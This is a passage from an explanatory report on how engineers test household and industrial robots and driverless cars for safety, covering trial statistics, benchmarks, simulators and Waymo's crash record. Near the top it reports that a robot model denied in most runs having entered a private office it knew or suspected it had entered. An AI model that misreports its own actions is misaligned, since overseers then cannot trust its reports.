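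| Give hot tea only to someone who can hold it | Hand over only drinks below 50°C | Serving tea hot |

In another failure that Bhamidipaty and colleagues observed, Claude Fable 5.1 denied in 62 of 100 runs that it had entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. The map boundary in the third row would have prevented this by keeping the robot out of the office. Engineers could prove that the boundary works without examining the model, provided the robot can locate itself.

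A fixed list of objects also makes the semantic filter of Brunke and colleagues easier to check. With 20 kinds of object and 12 spatial relationships, there are at most 20 × 19 × 12 = 4,560 questions about whether one object may be above, under or near another. People can review that many answers and store them in a table, so nobody has to trust the language model. Printed markers on the objects can replace the vision network's labels, though someone has to check that each marker is on the right object.

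Robots can also do useful work in restricted settings. EconoTimes reports that Google DeepMind's latest robotics system succeeded in 96% of attempts in a pick-and-pack pilot at Mercedes-Benz. The figure measures productivity rather than safety, but it comes from the kind of workplace where engineers can know every part in advance. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, argues that a benchmark such as ASIMOV-Agentic cannot establish what a specific robot is allowed to do at a specific site, and that this requires separate authorisation.

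Each substitute protects only against the hazards someone has listed, and the list can miss one like the gas tap, which takes almost no force to turn. Alt and colleagues regard safe behaviour in a kitchen with a child in it as an open problem, because there are too many possible situations to list. A family also brings home new things every week. The proof would remain valid if the tea robot touched only objects with markers, but when Maria bought a new mug, the robot would stop bringing her tea until someone added the mug to the list.

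## What physical trials and simulation can show when proof is unavailable

The tea robot needs a VLA model to use whatever mug Maria brings home, and nobody can yet prove a whole VLA model safe. Engineers can still run the robot and count its failures. This is quick for a chatbot, because a developer can send a million prompts to a thousand copies overnight. A robot arm makes one attempt at a time, at the speed of the task, and then someone has to clean up any spill and refill the cup. For *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired up to 30 full-time operators to run, reset and score such trials. Some of the most important trials can't be run, since nobody may use a real toddler to test whether a robot hands over scalding tea.

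### From failure-free trials to a failure rate

Suppose a robot fails on each errand with probability p, and the errands are independent. The chance of n errands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so large that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, so engineers can rule out that value with 95% confidence. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

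p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean errands, engineers can therefore say the failure rate is below about 1%. At ten errands a day, a robot could still fail about once every ten days. The 15% limit for FEARL's 18 collision-free trials comes from the exact version of this formula.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a robot fails less than once in a million hours, engineers need about three million hours without a failure, or 100 robots running nonstop for 3.4 years. If one failure occurs, they need 4.7 million hours. Confirming the estimated failure rate of Siemens's emergency stop by trial would require running 100 copies for more than 460 years. Engineers can estimate that rate without such a trial because they know how often switches fail and how the circuit connects them, but nobody has failure rates for the layers of a neural network.

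The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that later errands will resemble them. Testing a hundred robots in identical show kitchens reveals little about how they will perform in a cluttered kitchen. Because the robots all run the same model, an object that makes one robot fail will probably make the others fail too. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robots work through a series of jobs without a reset, warns against treating those jobs as independent. If a robot drops a part during its third job, the dropped part may cause the next ten jobs to fail.

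The model also has to stay the same throughout the trial. NVIDIA released GR00T N1.7 and introduced its successor within a single year, so a model tested in a 3.4-year trial would be replaced before the trial ended. The old model's results may still be relevant to the new one, but engineers who use them have to assume that the update made nothing worse.

### Ten to twenty trials per condition

Published tests of VLA models are far smaller. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, surveyed 13 papers that followed standard practice. They typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals. For a success rate p measured in n trials, the 95% margin of error is roughly

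±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With five successes in ten trials, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task, which reduces the margin to about 10 points.

The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 real and 200 simulated trials for each combination of task, policy and condition. The institute runs the policies blind and in random order. It warns that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power". The review adds that for claims about unfamiliar objects, the sample size is the number of objects tested, not the number of trials.

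Comparing two similar policies takes even more trials. If engineers record only success or failure, Arkhangelskiy estimates that detecting a five-point difference takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of trials. His alternative also uses the time each success took. It plots the share of operations each policy completed within t seconds and measures the largest gap between the two curves. This test distinguished two pairs of policies with 25 and 30 trials per type of object, but could not distinguish the best two. Rankings also depend on the measure used. On the same data, the policy ACT came third by one reasonable measure and first by another. The best model took about seven times as long per operation as a person steering the same arm.

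Engineers can also stop a comparison early. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a test that lets them check the evidence as it comes in and stop once it is sufficient, without raising the error rate. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed size. These methods greatly reduce the testing needed to find the better of two policies, but they do little for rare accidents, because engineers can't record the duration of a failure that hasn't happened yet.

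### Shared robots

Laboratories can share robots to spread the cost of physical trials. *RoboChallenge* (2025) lets developers run their models on their own computers and control ten robots over the internet in 30 table-top tasks. The tasks are the same for every developer, but they are limited to work around a fixed table.

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, gave up fixed tasks. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own scenes and instructions. They ran two policies in succession from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. A common way to turn such results into a ranking is to give each policy a skill θ, with

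P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

Atreya and colleagues extended this formula to account for task difficulty, because a task that is trivial for both policies provides little information about either. After 612 comparisons, their ranking came closer to the result of exhaustive testing than a conventional evaluation at one site did.

Nguyen and colleagues applied the idea on a much larger scale, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. They tested five VLA models and three general-purpose AI models. The general-purpose models rivalled the specialised ones, but none of the eight completed open-ended tasks reliably.

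In a second set of tests, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the VLA models on 100 demonstrations per task. GR00T N1.7 came first on one type of arm and π0.5 on two other robots. Across all the robots and their different tasks, the rankings had an agreement score of only 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings. No model completed any of the humanoid's five tasks. The rankings changed substantially between the two sets of tests, which is direct evidence that a model's results are a poor guide to how it will compare with others after further training.

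Even a stable ranking would not show whether a robot is safe, because it only compares models with each other. The best of eight models may still spill the tea in one out of ten attempts.

### Simulators and video models as judges

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, including trials with a simulated toddler nearby, without putting a real child at risk. How much the results tell us depends on how closely they match real trials. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) measured this for three simulators, using five VLA models, nine table-top tasks, 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. The table shows the correlation between simulated and real success rates when some aspect of the task changed. A value of 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

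| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Instruction | Unfamiliar object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.09 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| REALM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Each correlation is based on only five models, so the individual figures are rough. They still vary enough to show that a simulator can predict the effects of one kind of change well and another poorly. Briefly fine-tuning the VLA models on data from REALM raised its average correlation to 0.88, presumably because the models then handled the simulator's graphics better. Too much fine-tuning can lower the correlation, because the models start to repeat fixed movements.

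A high correlation between simulated and physical success rates doesn't mean the simulated rates are right. A simulator that halved every model's success rate would have a correlation of 1.

Learned world models can also rank policies accurately while mispredicting their success rates. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo to predict what a robot's four cameras will see after a planned movement. The policy uses the predicted images to choose its next movement, so it can be tested without a robot. The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. Veo ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. Each simulated episode lasted only eight seconds. Veo also had trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects,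 and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another.

The world model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) came closer to the actual rates, with an average error of 2.41 percentage points. That is accurate enough to choose between most policies, but it amounts to about 24 errands in a thousand, so a scalding rate of one in a thousand errands would be well within the error.

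Simulators are more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to add hazards to pictures of a robot's workspace, then ran the policy in Veo. When the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another scene, the robot was told to close a laptop and closed it on a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. This kind of search still works if the simulator is wrong fairly often, because a real trial confirms or refutes each failure it predicts. Simulated runs without a failure don't get that check, and a run may show no failure only because the simulator has the friction or contact forces wrong.

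### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

A few real trials can measure how wrong a simulator is on average. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, build on this in a method called SureSim. Engineers simulate a large number of scenes, pick some of them at random and repeat those on a real robot. If f is the simulated score in a scene and Y the real one, then

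estimate = average of f over all scenes + average of (Y − f) over the repeated scenes

Suppose the tea robot succeeds in 80% of 2,000 simulated scenes. Engineers repeat 60 of those scenes with the physical robot, which succeeds in 70% of them, compared with 82% in simulation. Subtracting this 12-point gap from 80% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 68%. The estimate can be sound even if the simulator is badly biased, because engineers use the repeated scenes to measure the bias and correct for it.

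Extra simulated scenes help only up to a point, because the correction still depends on 60 real trials. The method beats using those 60 trials alone only if Y − f varies less from scene to scene than Y does. When Y and f vary equally, the variance of the difference is

Var(Y − f) = 2(1 − ρ) × Var(Y)

where ρ is the correlation between them, so ρ has to be above 0.5. This correlation compares individual scenes. A simulator that ranks models well may still be poor at predicting whether one attempt with one mug will succeed.

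Badithela and colleagues tested the method with 60 real evaluations at a time. It saved more than 25% of the real trials when the correlation was 0.72, and more than 20% when it was 0.59. In a third case, the correlation was about −0.05 and the method saved no trials. Saving a quarter helps, but it would still leave more than two million hours of a three-million-hour requirement.

The guarantee also assumes that the scenes are independent random samples of the conditions the robot will meet, but nobody has a list of all kitchens to sample from. Badithela and colleagues used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, to represent the real world, and took most of their additional simulated objects from a separate collection. Even with perfect sampling, testing can miss rare simulator errors. If simulation and reality agree in all 60 scenes tested in both, they could still disagree in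 up to about 5% of scenes by the 3/n rule, possibly including those with a wet mug or a child.

### 271 million miles without a driver

Driverless cars provide by far the most physical evidence about machines that move autonomously around people. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had logged 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, that is about 14 million hours, more than four times the hours the robot fleet in the earlier example would need.

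Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes, compared with more than 1,000 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent. To make the comparison fair, the company adjusts the human figures for injury crashes not reported to the police and for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

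The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, reached a similar result. Its study excluded minor collisions that police would not normally attend. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (Safe Home Alabama, 2026) and 81% fewer crashes with injuries (Streetsblog NYC, 2026). No equivalent figures exist for Waymo's competitors. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

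The evidence that these cars injure fewer people on city streets is therefore very strong, but it is much weaker for deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, and Waymo says it can't yet draw a statistical conclusion.

The figures also combine many versions of the software. Waymo says separating the versions would leave too few miles for each. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says the constant changes make firm conclusions difficult. The current software may well be safer than the average of its predecessors, but the combined figures cannot show whether it is.

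### Closed lanes on the freeway

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Sataua reports that six days earlier, three of the cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

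Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. In April and May its cars had entered closed freeway sections at least 13 times. The American Bazaar (2026) reports the US regulator's explanation that the system either failed to detect the closure signs or prioritized avoiding other hazards. The company recalled nearly 4,000 cars, changed the software and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

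The ban doesn't contradict the crash statistics. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles, and it counts crashes, of which these incidents caused none. Even a comparison that included freeways might have missed the problem, because a crash rate is an average:

overall rate = sum over all kinds of scene of (share of miles) × (crash rate in that scene)

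If one mile in 100,000 is driven through a closed work zone, and the cars crash there 1,000 times as often as elsewhere, those miles raise the overall crash rate by only 1%, so an 82% reduction would still look like about 82%. That average is the right figure for someone choosing a taxi, but a road worker needs the crash rate in the work zone.

Failure rates for a particular scene are hard to obtain because someone has to count how often the scene occurs. In May, Waymo said its cars passed construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. That is about 600,000 passes over two months, so 13 wrong entries would be roughly one in 46,000. But the 600,000 apparently include ordinary street works, while all 13 entries happened on freeways, so the failure rate per freeway closure must be higher.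 The published figures don't show how much higher.

An average also applies only while the mix of scenes stays the same. When Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers in November 2025, closures at freeway speed became a larger share of the scenes its cars faced, and years of city driving had barely tested how the cars handled them.

Collecting such evidence would be harder for a household robot. Unlike general-purpose VLA robots, Waymo's cars do one job, on roads with written rules and standard signs, and remote staff can advise them in uncertain situations. They still misread a closed lane after a recall meant to prevent that error. The tea robot accepts any instruction and handles objects that nobody has listed, so its hours of operation are spread over far more kinds of scene.

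Developers can stage a rare scene instead of waiting for it to occur. If a child grabs at the cup in one errand out of 10,000, a robot would need about three million errands to encounter this 300 times. A team with a child-sized dummy and lukewarm water could stage it 300 times in a few days and, if nothing went wrong, estimate that the failure rate in that scene is below about 1%. But the team would have to think of the scene first, and the result would hold for real children only if the robot's model responded to the dummy as it would to a child.
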